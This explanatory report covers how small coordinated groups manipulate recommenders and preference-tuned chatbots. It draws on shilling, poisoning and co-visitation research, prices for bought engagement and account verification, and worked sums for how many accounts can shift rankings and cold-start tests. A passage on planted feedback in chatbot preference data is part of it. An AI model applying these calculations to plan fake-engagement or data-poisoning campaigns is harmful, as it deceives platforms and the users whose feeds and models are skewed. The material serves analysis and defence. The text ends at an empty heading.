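# How small coordinated groups can manipulate recommenders and AI systems that learn from user feedback

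## Background on recommenders, feedback and coordinated groups

A recommender is software that chooses and ranks items for each user from records of past behaviour. It picks the next video on YouTube, the suggested products on Amazon and most of the posts in a social media feed. Because the records come from users, one person's clicks affect what strangers see. This influence is usually intended, since the choices of many unconnected people roughly indicate what others might like. A coordinated group is a set of people or accounts that act on a shared plan to change what such a system does for others. The group may want to get a song into more playlists or move a rival's product off the first page. If the system is a chatbot that its maker retrains on users' ratings, the group may want it to give a different kind of answer.

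### How behaviour becomes a ranking

The simplest recommender is a popularity chart. It counts purchases, plays or votes and shows everybody the items with the highest counts. Anyone who can add to the count can change the ranking, and a hundred extra plays matter far more to an obscure song than to a hit.

Collaborative filtering makes the chart personal, on the assumption that people who acted alike in the past will like the same things in future. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, worked with two classic versions of it and with data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran at the University of Minnesota. The user-based version searches for the people whose past ratings most resemble those of the user in question, her "neighbours", and predicts her rating of a film like this:

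predicted rating = her own average + the weighted average of (each neighbour's rating of the film − that neighbour's own average)

Each neighbour is weighted by similarity to the user. Suppose Maria gives films 3.4 stars on average, and two of her neighbours have rated a film she has not seen. One, with similarity 0.8, gave it 5 stars against a personal average of 3.5. The other, with similarity 0.4, gave it 3 stars, which equals his average. The weighted average of the differences between their ratings and their personal averages is (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0) / 1.2 = 1. Adding this to Maria's average gives a prediction of 4.4, which puts the film near the top of her list. Lam and Riedl set the number of neighbours at 20, so 20 people out of thousands determined each prediction.

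The item-based version compares films instead of people. It treats two films as similar when the same people rated them alike, and recommends Maria films similar to the ones she liked. Most shoppers know this method as "Customers who bought this also bought that."

Large platforms now use machine-learned models with many more inputs, but the logic has changed less than one might expect. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, most large platforms estimate a user's reaction to a post from the reactions of similar users to similar posts. Both kinds of similarity are based mainly on behaviour. Users are similar if they engaged with the same posts, and posts are similar if the same users engaged with them. To save computing time, a fast first step narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates, and a slower model scores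 only those. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, introduced in 2018, is one example of how scoring can work. A model predicts the probability that the user will like, comment on or reshare a post. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers chose by hand, adds up the results and adjusts the total for how close the user is to the poster. X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X's accompanying documentation also describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted reactions.

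People mostly react to what appears on their screens, so each round of recommendations shapes the data used to train the next model. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated this feedback loop with purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each simulated user chose from the recommended list with a fixed probability and otherwise chose independently, and the recommender was retrained at the end of every period. Over time, each user's consumption narrowed under every recommender tested, while demand across all users often became concentrated on popular items. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found the same concentration in a model of online retail under most of the recommenders it covered.

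Some of this may come from the set-up of the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, in which 40% of the options that a user considers when choosing alone are already globally popular. Both papers study ordinary demand rather than planted demand. They are good evidence that the loop can concentrate attention, but they don't measure how far it would spread a group's signals.

The feedback loop also affects the opinions people state. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) showed users a predicted rating as they rated an item, and the users tended to rate towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. Lam and Riedl recognized that an inflated prediction can therefore draw inflated ratings from honest users, whose ratings then influence others. However, the 2003 study also found that users could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

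All of these methods need a history, which new users don't have. This is called the cold-start problem. At first, the system has to rely on what other people did, on facts such as the user's language and location, and on trial items that test her interests. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, demographic facts matter most when a user joins and rapidly lose importance once she starts to click. Until then, she has no behaviour of her own to offset other people's signals, so a group can reach her more easily than it can reach an established user. New items also have a cold-start problem, because a film with seven ratings has few honest ratings to outweigh the planted ones.

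### Engagement signals, explicit feedback and AI models

The records contain two kinds of evidence. An engagement signal is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of interest, such as a click, a view, a share or time spent watching. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a tap on "Not Interested". The two categories overlap, because users press "like" deliberately but platforms usually count likes as engagement.

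Engagement signals are plentiful. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves records on more than half a million of them. But people also watch things they dislike, or leave a video running while they make dinner. Roy, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, rate explicit feedback as more dependable than engagement signals. Explicit feedback can also record dislike, which a click cannot, but few users give it. When honest ratings are few, a given number of planted ones makes up a larger share of the total.

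Many recommenders use both. The dating app Hinge records every swipe as a statement of interest and later asks users how their dates went, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute cites as a promising model. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta give the fullest account of a combined system in *Retentive Relevance*. They asked users of a video feed how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries around the turn of 2025. They used these answers to build a model that predicts survey responses, and used its output to adjust the scores in the last stage of ranking. In a 14-day live experiment, the adjustment improved engagement, retention and content quality. The survey appeared at random, so users could not choose which posts to give feedback on, as they can with a thumbs-up button.

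Chatbots often have such a button. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Its developers can use people's judgements of its answers to train it further, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. This is called preference tuning. In the simplest case, a person compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one.

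People cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers often train a reward model on human judgements to score answers, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model serves much the same purpose as Meta's stand-in for the survey. A single rating can have effects well beyond the answer it was given to, because the reward model learns from rated answers how to score unrated ones.

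A feedback-learning AI system is an AI model trained partly on users' judgements. Ratings of a chatbot's answers can change what it writes, even for people who never rated anything, whereas film ratings in a recommender only change who sees the film.

### Fake accounts, paid people and volunteers

Coordinated groups differ in who controls the accounts. In the simplest case, one party runs many fake accounts, which security researchers call Sybils. That party may be a single person using a script.

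Paid groups are real people who use real accounts to click, rate or review for money. In 2004, Lam and Riedl gave the example of members of the auction site eBay who bought good ratings from other members to improve their own reputations.

Volunteers take part because they care about the result. They may be fans who want their favourite singer to reach more listeners, or users who object to what a platform promotes and change their own behaviour in protest. A campaign can mix all of these, for example with a paid organiser, a few hundred sincere supporters and some fake accounts.

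A recommender may be unable to distinguish coordinated feedback from independent feedback. Suppose 200 accounts add the same song to their playlists in one week. The interaction record contains the account numbers, the song and the times, but no log records why each account added it. A script could have produced that record, as could 200 paid workers, 200 fans who agreed on it after a concert, or 200 strangers who heard the song and liked it. Platforms also hold other information, such as the devices and payment details behind an account. This helps most against fake accounts, because one operator has to run them all, and much less against real people with long, ordinary histories.

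Researchers therefore classify and name these cases by aim. They call it "manipulation" or an "attack" when a seller arranges high ratings for a bad product, but usually "collective action" when people with a cause do something very similar. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes a study with Celestine Mendler-Dünner in which fans promote an under-represented artist by strategically placing one song in playlists they control. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested this on a recommender model that a major streaming service had made public, and concluded that such strategies can work without necessarily being adversarial.

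*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) asks whether designers should welcome such groups. According to the paper, taking part in them is often a form of "algorithmic protest". In its mathematical model, under certain conditions, a group's coordinated choices improve both recommendations and the platform's own results without making any user worse off. One condition for users to prefer acting together is that the majority care about the minority whose tastes the system serves badly. Fans and protesters sometimes meet this condition, but it is an assumption about motives.

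Judging a coordinated group by its aim leaves out its effect on other people. A recommendation list has a fixed number of places, so a song that fans push up takes a place from another song, and the listeners who get it did not agree to the plan. Benevolent and dishonest groups also pose the same technical problem for anyone assessing how exposed a system is, since a method that works for one will generally work for the other. Whether the operator should stop them is a separate decision.

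### From shilling to poisoned feedback

Research on manipulating recommenders is nearly as old as the commercial systems. Automated collaborative filtering dates from 1994, and Amazon and Netflix were using recommenders at scale by about 2000. *Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002) presented an early attack on collaborative filtering, and *Robust Collaborative Recommendation* (Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley, 2011) dates active research on the problem from 2002. The practice was usually called "shilling", after the accomplice who pretends to be a satisfied customer. A more technical name is profile injection, which means adding accounts with chosen ratings or interactions to influence a recommender's output.

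Lam and Riedl's experiments became the standard early reference. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to a copy of the MovieLens data, which had about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. Each fake user gave the top rating to 22 target films and plausible ratings to all the others. Lam and Riedl then counted how many target films appeared, on average, in each user's first 40 recommendations.

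With the user-based method, the count was 0.57 before the attack. Adding 100 of the better-informed fake users, about 1.3% of all users, raised it by 1,918%, to between 11 and 12 of the 40 places. The item-based method used the same data and had similar accuracy, but it was much harder for a small group to manipulate. Its count started at 0.24 and stayed below 0.8 in every attempt to promote the targets.

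The experiments also showed that the usual quality checks were poor at revealing attacks. Average prediction error, the standard measure at the time, never rose by more than 0.023 of a star, because the damage was confined to a few films among thousands. Lam and Riedl, who ran a live recommender, found this unnerving and said that their own site might already be under successful attack. Their result is a limited guide to present systems because they tested a copy of the data, the fake users rated every film in the catalogue, and the input was star ratings, whereas a modern feed relies mainly on engagement.

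Security researchers later came to treat shilling as one form of poisoning, which means changing what a model learns by supplying chosen training data, such as ratings. After developers began training chatbots on human preferences, researchers also planted false judgements in that data and measured how the resulting models behaved. Over roughly the same years, researchers studying algorithmic collective action approached the problem from the group's point of view and asked how many people would have to act together to change a learning system's behaviour.

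## Defining the group, its aim and its budget

The number of accounts a group needs depends on what the accounts can do and what counts as success. A hundred accounts that each rate one song have much less influence than a hundred that each rate the whole catalogue, and it is easier to get a song recommended to new users than to everyone. Security researchers call a written statement of such assumptions a threat model. For a recommender, it should give the number of accounts, the group's share of the data, what the group knows about the system, what it can do, its aim and the audience it wants to reach.

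### Writing down the threat

The group share, α, is the fraction of users or training records that the group controls. If 100 coordinated accounts join a music service with 9,900 other users, α is 100/10,000, or 1%. The group's share of records can be very different from its share of users. In Lam and Riedl's largest attack, fake users made up 1.3% of users but supplied about a quarter of all ratings, because each of them rated every film.

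*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) sets a stricter budget, allowing fake accounts equal to 1% of the genuine users, each with no more interactions than the average user. The group therefore also supplies at most about 1% of the records. Checking for such a cap matters when comparing papers, because two that report success with "1% fake users" can describe groups of very different strength.

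Researchers usually test two extremes of the group's knowledge: white-box, where the attacker knows the recommendation model completely, and black-box, where the attacker doesn't know the model but may have some of the data. The 2023 paper concentrates on the white-box case to find the most damage an attacker could do in theory. Outsiders rarely know that much, so black-box results are closer to what a seller or a fan club could try. *IndirectAD* (2025) assumes that the attacker has part of the training data, which is plausible because companies such as Amazon and the games shop Steam have published some of theirs. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) expresses the attacker's knowledge as the percentage of the training data they can see.

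The permitted actions normally include opening accounts and using them to click, rate or comment, up to some limit per account. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, note that attackers sometimes alter features of the items too. Papers on fake accounts usually assume that all the accounts are new. That assumption fits someone using a script but not volunteers, whose accounts have real histories and who may refuse to rate songs they have never heard.

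A group may want to promote an item, suppress it or make the recommendations worse in general. According to Wang and colleagues, individual sellers typically pursue the first two aims, and competitors of the platform often pursue the third. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) uses the older names for these aims, "push", "nuke" and "random vandalism". It treats suppression as a form of promotion, because a group can push other items up until the unwanted one drops off the list. This works in principle but may take far more effort. To remove the third item from a list of ten, the group has to get eight other items to overtake it, whereas promotion requires moving only one item.

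The audience may be all users, a segment such as jazz listeners, or new users. For attacks on a segment, *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) subtracts the hit rate among other users from the hit rate in the segment. The hit rate is the share of users whose recommendation list includes the target. The difference shows how precise the attack was but doesn't show its scale, since hit rates of 30% and 20% give the same difference as 10% and 0%. Reporting both rates avoids this problem.

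A complete description for the music service might specify a group with 100 new accounts, or 1% of the total. Within a month, each account can save one chosen song and have up to 20 other interactions. The group wants the song to appear in the first ten recommendations shown to people who join during that month. It can read public playlists but knows nothing about the model.

### From a better rank to extra exposure

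The simplest measure of success is the change in the target's rank, its position when the recommender sorts the whole catalogue for a user, but this is a poor measure of visibility because people see only the top of the list. A song that climbs from 5,000th to 50th place still won't be seen by anyone whose app shows ten songs. In an offline test in *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026), an obscure film rose by about 1,250 places on average without ever reaching a top 20. With a larger group, the film rose only about 165 places more, but its success rate at reaching the top 20 increased to 97%.

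Many papers therefore report the hit ratio, which is the percentage of users whose list includes the target. The count should leave out the group's own accounts, since a recommender may well show them the song they have just promoted. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) counts hits only among genuine users whose identities the attacker does not know. The 2025 paper on review generation also excludes users who have already interacted with the target, because it is not new to them.

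Li and colleagues count slots instead of users, so a song that the same person gets on ten days counts ten times. Their main measure is the target's share of everything that the system shows to outsiders:

exposure share = outsiders' slots that contain the target / all outsiders' slots

Most items would get some exposure anyway. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, for instance, the target items had hit rates of about 1.0% to 1.5% before any attack. To separate the group's effect from this background, Li and colleagues run each simulation twice with the same users, items, recommender and starting point for random choices. The target is in the catalogue both times, but the group acts only in one of the runs. Two more measures follow:

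exposure lift = exposure share with the group − exposure share without it

extra exposures per interaction = (exposures with the group − exposures without it) / interactions by the group

Suppose the music service shows ten songs to each of 1,000 new users, which makes 10,000 slots. Without the group, the target song fills 20 of them, or 0.2%. With the group, it fills 320, or 3.2%, so the exposure lift is 3 percentage points. If each of the 100 accounts saved the song once, the group gained 300 exposures from 100 interactions, or 3 per interaction.

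A lift of 3 points is larger than it may sound, because a list does not normally contain the same song twice, so one song can fill at most one slot in ten. In this example, the share of new users who have the song in their list rises from 2% to 32%.

The lift also depends on which users are counted. If the recommendations for the service's 8,900 established users stay the same, the lift across all 9,900 outsiders is 300 out of 99,000 slots, or 0.3 percentage points. An operator who watches only the overall figure could easily miss a campaign that reaches almost a third of new users.

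The third measure depends heavily on which interactions one counts. If each account also makes 20 other interactions, the group's total rises to 2,100 and the gain falls to 0.14 exposures per interaction. Li and colleagues point out that the measure relies on the assumption that every interaction takes the same effort. This is a reasonable simplification for a script, but a volunteer takes much longer to write a review than to click.

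Exposure here means that the system put the song in a user's list, whether or not the user scrolled down to it or played it. Li and colleagues report engagement separately, as the target's fraction of all clicks, likes, comments and shares by outsiders, with comments counted double and shares triple. They treat exposure as the stronger evidence because it comes straight from the lists, whereas the reactions in their simulation come from an artificial model of user behaviour.

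The same formulas work for suppression, where a successful group produces a negative lift. A group that wants to make the whole system worse has no target item, so the formulas don't apply. The natural measure of its success is the drop in recommendation accuracy for outsiders.

### What engagement and accounts cost

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research organisation in Riga, has tested since 2019 how well social media platforms resist commercial manipulation. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment. The researchers registered 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. Between September and November, they ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025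 shares. Including followers, the total was over 100,000 units of engagement, which the researchers traced to 30,011 fake accounts.

The widely repeated price of €252 for all this engagement is uncertain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give that figure both for the engagement on ordinary posts and for a separate test with advertisements, whose two listed costs, €130 and €121, add up to €251. In the same publication, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit puts the total paid to the ten sellers at about $230. By either figure, the engagement cost a few hundred euros at most, or a fraction of a cent per unit.

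Prices and removal rates varied widely between platforms. The table combines removal figures from Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues with PPC Land's prices for a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers.

| Platform | Price of the basket | Engagement still online after four weeks | Fake accounts removed after five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €12.08 | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | €12.05 | 56% | 55% |
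| VKontakte | €3.52 | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | €2.73 | 79% | 39% |
| TikTok | €2.36 | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| Instagram | €1.73 | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | €1.41 | 100% | 55% |

TikTok has two figures for remaining engagement because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give 68.13% in their table and 83.13% in their text.

Removing fake engagement raises its effective price. If all parts of the basket disappear at the same rate, buying enough to have a full basket left after four weeks costs about €28 on X but only €1.41 on Bluesky. But removal may come too late, since a recommender can react to a like long before the platform deletes it. On average, sellers delivered about three-quarters of the ordered engagement within three days. Engagement can also remain after the accounts are deleted, as it did on VKontakte, a Russian social network that removed nearly all of the fake accounts.

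A group that wants to run its own accounts also has to budget for phone verification. Most platforms text a one-time code before they open an account, and vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive it. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied a year of prices from the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which covers more than 500 online platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 as $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. According to the index's *Methodology*, prices are weighted by the number of verifications on offer, so the averages reflect vendors' stock, which may differ from what customers buy.

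The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. A group has to pay those prices only if its accounts must look local. On WhatsApp and Telegram, an account's phone number reveals its country, and in the 30 days before national elections prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The team found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where someone can register an account in one country and use it to reach people in another. For those platforms, the price in the cheapest country is a better guide to a group's costs than the price where the audience lives.

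The global average price was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and 12 cents for Amazon, compared with $1.02 for WhatsApp. These prices don't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one big vendor and more than 90% with another. At the lower rate, a buyer needs almost five attempts per account. Platforms may also reject an account whose number is valid. According to The Jerusalem Post, WhatsApp also screens users by technical and behavioural signals.

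### What the prices leave out

Bought engagement is an input to a group's campaign, not a result of it. A seller's accounts can like a post 100 times without any real user seeing it, and neither the NATO centre's experiment nor the Cambridge index covers whether the purchases changed other people's feeds. PPC Land reports that €10 bought about 156,000 views on X, but these views were fake, so they also count as an input.

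In the advertising test, which came closer to buying an audience, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used purchased accounts to run ads. For €130 they got 206,234 views and 200 likes, which they expected to come naturally from people the platforms showed the ads to. That is roughly 1,600 views per euro, a benchmark for the cost of an extra exposure. A group that pays more than this per exposure through coordinated activity could probably reach more people by advertising, unless the platform would reject its ad. It might still prefer coordination if it wants its content to look like an ordinary recommendation. The ads drew only about one like per 1,000 views, so a large number of views can bring little response.

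Buyers of engagement baskets also get a different service from the one most offline experiments assume. They in effect rent accounts for one action and don't choose what else those accounts do. That may be enough to inflate a popularity count, but a profile injection attack also requires control of each account's other interactions, because they determine which users the account resembles. The cost of such an attack therefore includes registering the accounts and giving each one a suitable history.

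To build that history, a group can open accounts and use them like ordinary customers for weeks before the campaign, or buy accounts that someone else has prepared. The University of Cambridge mentions small vendors who create and "farm" accounts by hand, but its index covers only the price of text-message verification. Prices for accounts that are ready to run ads give some idea of how much more a prepared account costs. According to PPC Land, an ordinary Facebook account costs €0.086 and an ad-ready one €1.44, about 17 times as much. On YouTube the prices are €0.067 and €12.93, a difference of more than 190 times. This is only a proxy, because the buyer pays for access to the advertising system as well as for the account's age.

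Volunteers already have accounts with histories, and they may work for free, but somebody has to find them, explain the plan and persuade them to act at about the same time. If one in ten fans who read an appeal follows it, a group of 200 requires 2,000 readers, and an appeal with that many readers is hard to keep secret from the platform. Paid workers are easier to recruit on schedule, but the organiser has to pay them again for every campaign and check that they did the work.

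Finally, groups lose accounts. In the NATO centre's experiment, an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts across the seven platforms were gone after five weeks, up from about 13% in 2024. Offline experiments usually ignore these losses. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that a low group share only reduces the number of accounts an attacker needs, and that its tests do not cover all of a platform's defences against abuse. The number of accounts in an offline experiment is therefore the number still active when the recommender learns from them.

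The number of accounts to acquire is therefore the number that must survive divided by the survival rate. On Facebook, where 61% of the fake accounts survived for five weeks, a group that wants 1,000 at the end has to start with about 1,640. At €0.086 each, they cost around €140. Ad-ready accounts would cost about €2,360 if the group lost them at the same rate, excluding labour. On X, where only 18% survived, the group would have to start with more than 5,500. These survival rates come from accounts that also promoted cryptocurrency scams and political content for other customers, so a group that uses its own accounts sparingly might lose fewer.

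## How signals from a few accounts reach new users

Accounts that survive a platform's purges are useful to a group only if their signals affect what the recommender shows other people. How that happens depends on the recommender's design, and large services combine several designs. A video app may have a trending page, a column of related videos, a personal feed and a separate channel for testing new uploads. A new user can see all four in her first ten minutes, but a group has to change a different quantity to influence each one.

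### Popularity and trending lists

On a popularity chart, a new user gets the same list as everybody else, and the group moves the number that the chart sorts by. If that number is a raw total, old favourites stay on top and a small group can rarely catch up with them. A service can avoid this by ranking items by a rate, such as likes per view. A plain rate has the opposite weakness, because an item with one view and one like would score 100%. Designers deal with this by smoothing, which means adding a fixed number of imaginary observations to every item. For example:

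score = (likes + 5) / (views + 100)

An item's score is its likes divided by its views, and every item starts as if 100 people had already seen it and 5 had liked it. An item that then gets 5 likes in 100 views scores 10/200, or 5%. If twenty coordinated accounts view and like it, the score rises to 30/220, or 13.6%. If the group instead waits until the item has 10,000 organic views and 500 likes, the score is still 5%, but the same twenty accounts raise it only to 525/10,120, or 5.2%. The group would then need 1,010 accounts to reach 13.6%.

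In general, k coordinated views with likes raise the score by

k × (1 − previous score) / (previous views + 100 + k)

Most items have a low previous score, so the result depends almost entirely on how many views the group adds relative to the number the item already has. When the group acts and how little data the item has therefore matter more than the total number of accounts.

Twenty accounts can raise an item's score enough to bring it more real viewers, but the score stays high only if enough of those viewers like the item. If 1,000 people see it after the group has acted and 5% of them like it, the score falls from 13.6% to 80/1,220, or 6.6%. After 10,000 such views, it is down to 5.2%. If 12% of the 1,000 like it, the score is 12.3%, and it would be close to that even without the group's likes. The group may also influence the viewers' reactions a little, since Cosley and colleagues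 found that people shift their ratings towards the number they see on the screen.

Trending lists measure how quickly items gain engagement, such as likes in the past hour. A group has the most effect on them when its members act all at once, and their activity stops counting once the hour is over. Lists that rank by views alone lack the correction described above. A place on the list brings an item more views, which can keep it there even if few people like it.

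### "People who viewed this also viewed"

Co-visitation recommenders count how often the same people visit two items. *RecSys 2010* (2010), a researcher's summary of a conference poster by the YouTube team, describes a simple version. For each pair of videos, the system counts the users who viewed both within 24 hours and adjusts the count for the videos' popularity:

relatedness = users who viewed both videos / popularity adjustment

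A group can influence what a new user sees even if she has no viewing history. If a friend sends her a link to a hit song, the list of recommendations beside it comes entirely from what earlier visitors watched. To get an item into that list, the group has its accounts view both the hit and the item it wants to promote, which raises the count of times the two were viewed together. Yang, Gong and Cai tried this on real websites and concluded in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017) that an attacker can make such systems recommend items of the attacker's choice.

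The popularity adjustment stops hits from looking related to everything, but it also makes obscure items easier to promote. As Search Engine Journal explains, a candidate with few views gets a higher relatedness score from the same number of shared viewers. Suppose the score is the number of shared viewers divided by the candidate's total viewers. An established video that shares 500 of its 10,000 viewers with a hit scores 5%, as does an obscure video that shares 5 of its 100. If 20 more accounts watch both the hit and the obscure video, the obscure video's score rises to 25/120, or 20.8%. If they watch the hit and the established video instead, the established video's score rises only to 5.2%.

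Requiring a minimum number of shared viewers limits the influence of small groups. According to Google's *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, many users have to watch two videos in sequence before a co-watching system identifies the videos as related. If a service ignores pairs with fewer than 50 shared viewers, the twenty accounts in the example have no effect. A service that adjusts for popularity without setting such a minimum is much more exposed to manipulation than one that does both.

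The hit video's audience limits how many people can see the target video beside it. If some of them click on the target, they also count as viewers of both videos, so the link between the two no longer depends on the group. An operator therefore has to correct the counts of shared viewers for the recommender's own influence on what people watch together, as Search Engine Journal also notes. If nobody clicks, a count that covers only the past 24 hours drops the group's visits by the next day.

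### Latent-factor and graph models

Personal feeds often rely on latent-factor models, which describe each user and each item by a short list of numbers learned from past behaviour. One number might turn out to separate fans of horror films from people who avoid them, although nobody labels it that way. A common version predicts a rating as follows:

predicted rating = average of all ratings + user's usual deviation + item's usual deviation + match between the user's and the item's numbers

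The model has no data on a new user's usual deviation or her match with any item, so it sets both to zero. Its prediction is then the overall average plus the item's deviation, which ranks items by general popularity. A group can move the item's deviation in much the same way as it moves a smoothed like rate. Suppose the average rating on a service is 3.5 stars, and a film has seven honest ratings that also average 3.5. The model smooths each film's ratings by adding ten imaginary average ones. Ten coordinated 5-star ratings then raise the film's deviation from zero to (10 × 1.5) / (7 + 10 + 10), or 0.56 stars, and the model predicts 4.06 stars for every new user. If the film had 1,000 honest ratings, the same ten would add about 0.015 stars. These figures are approximate because a real model learns all the terms together.

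Once a new user has rated or watched a few things, the recommender can match them with accounts that have similar histories. TikTok, for example, may recommend a video because someone who engaged with two of the same videos as the user also engaged with that one. If a group's accounts interact with both a popular item and the target, the model treats the two as similar and recommends the target to people who start with the popular item, so the group now influences a segment of users instead of everyone.

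Graph models make the same connection by following links. They treat users and items as points and draw a line for every interaction. In the simplest version, the system starts from a song that the new user has just saved, steps to a random listener of that song and then to a random song on that listener's list. It repeats this many times and recommends the songs it reaches most often. Suppose the song has 1,000 listeners, of whom 20 belong to the group and have saved only this song and the target. The chance of reaching the target through them is 20/1,000 × 1/2, or 1%. The other 980 listeners have saved 100 songs each, so each song on their lists has only a 1/100 chance of being picked. Even a song that all 980 had saved would be reached through them only 0.98% of the time. Designers can reduce the group's influence by giving less weight to accounts with very short lists.

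Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018) report that with 1% fake users, their attack on graph-based recommenders could get an item recommended to 580 times more normal users in certain scenarios. Such an increase is possible only if fewer than 0.2% of normal users were recommended the item beforehand, so the multiple is a poor guide to how many people the attack reached in total.

With either kind of model, the group's signals normally have no effect until the next retraining. After that, their effect grows if honest users play the target, which creates more links to it, and fades if honest users ignore it, because the new records favor the items they do like.

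### Feeds that test new items on a small audience

None of these models can place a video that nobody has watched, so large platforms give new items a trial. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google runs, which sets aside a fixed amount of traffic where new items compete only with each other. An item passes if it becomes "discoverable", meaning the main recommender later shows it at least a minimum number of times. *Online Matching* (2023) describes another Google system, which uses at most 2% of user traffic to explore new videos. Facebook Reels has a quota for new videos, according to *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024).

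A new user may land in an item's trial audience by chance, but most of the items she sees have already passed a trial. The group changes an item's early engagement rate when the system has the least other evidence about the item. In the system that Wang, Jiao and colleagues describe, items with poor prospects get test traffic in proportion to their feedback, up to a cap, so good early feedback gets an item a larger trial. The cap limits what a group can gain directly, and the item still has to do well in the main recommender.

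*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation that promotes videos in stages. A new video first gets about 200 to 500 impressions with a random audience. It enters the general pool if more than 15% of those impressions lead to engagement, and the "viral pool" if it draws more than 100 interactions an hour. These thresholds are simulation settings, not figures from a real platform, but they illustrate how early engagement can affect a video's reach.

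Suppose a video gets 300 impressions and 10% of ordinary viewers engage with it, so it would fail the first test. If the platform picks the audience at random, a group that controls 1% of all accounts will have about three of them in it, which raises the rate to only about 10.9%. To pass, the group would need 17 accounts among the 300, and it would have to control almost 6% of all accounts to get that many on average. But if the system also counts people who open the video through a direct link, 18 accounts are enough, however many users the platform has. The second threshold is an absolute number, so it gives no protection on a large platform. A group of 51 accounts could cross it if each one liked and commented within the hour.

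Anyone assessing a staged feed should therefore find out whose engagement counts towards the test. Some designs let a coordinated group join the first audience. *SocRipple* (2025) proposes showing a new video first to the creator's followers, and a group's accounts can follow the creator in advance. Followers are a sensible first audience for an honest creator because they are likely to enjoy the video. The system then ranks new videos for each person partly by how many similar users engaged with them in the past 24 hours. It learns these similarities from past behaviour, so this second step reaches people with some history before complete newcomers.

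The outcome also depends on what the system assumes about an item before any feedback arrives. Many platforms use Thompson sampling, a method that keeps a range of plausible success rates for each item, draws one at random from each range and shows the item with the highest draw. Items whose success rates are uncertain sometimes draw high and get shown. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, criticise the usual starting assumption, which is equivalent to one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It gives every new item an expected success rate of 50%, far above what most content achieves. It is also so weak that twenty coordinated successes, with no other data, raise the estimate to 21/22, or about 95%.

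Zhao and colleagues' alternative ties the starting assumption about a new item to the best current item. In a 20-day test on a gaming platform, using thumbnails that advertise games, the assumption for a new thumbnail had a tenth of the weight of the evidence on the best one. If the best thumbnail has 100,000 views, the new one starts with the equivalent of 10,000. Twenty coordinated successes would then raise a starting estimate of 5% by less than 0.2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues wanted to reduce wasted impressions, which fell by 21% in relative terms, and they did not test manipulation. Resistance to small groups would be a side effect, and good new items would also need more evidence to raise their estimates. The platform's existing system erased the history of all a game's thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so a few signals could again shift the estimates even for thumbnails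 that had accumulated plenty of evidence.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that large systems typically update in batches, often every two to eight hours. Neither honest nor planted feedback has any effect until the next update. This delay can make manipulation harder if the item gets thousands of ordinary views before the update, because they dilute the planted ones. The delay makes little difference for an item with hardly any views.

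The period when a recommender has little data varies in length. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) compared better-informed starting assumptions with a uniform one for choosing which comments to show. The better-informed assumptions helped most when a comment had between 10 and 49 earlier impressions, and their advantage shrank with more impressions. Below ten, the difference was not statistically significant. The result concerns honest feedback, but it suggests that in such a system a small amount of extra information has the most influence during the first few dozen impressions.

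### Are new users the most exposed?

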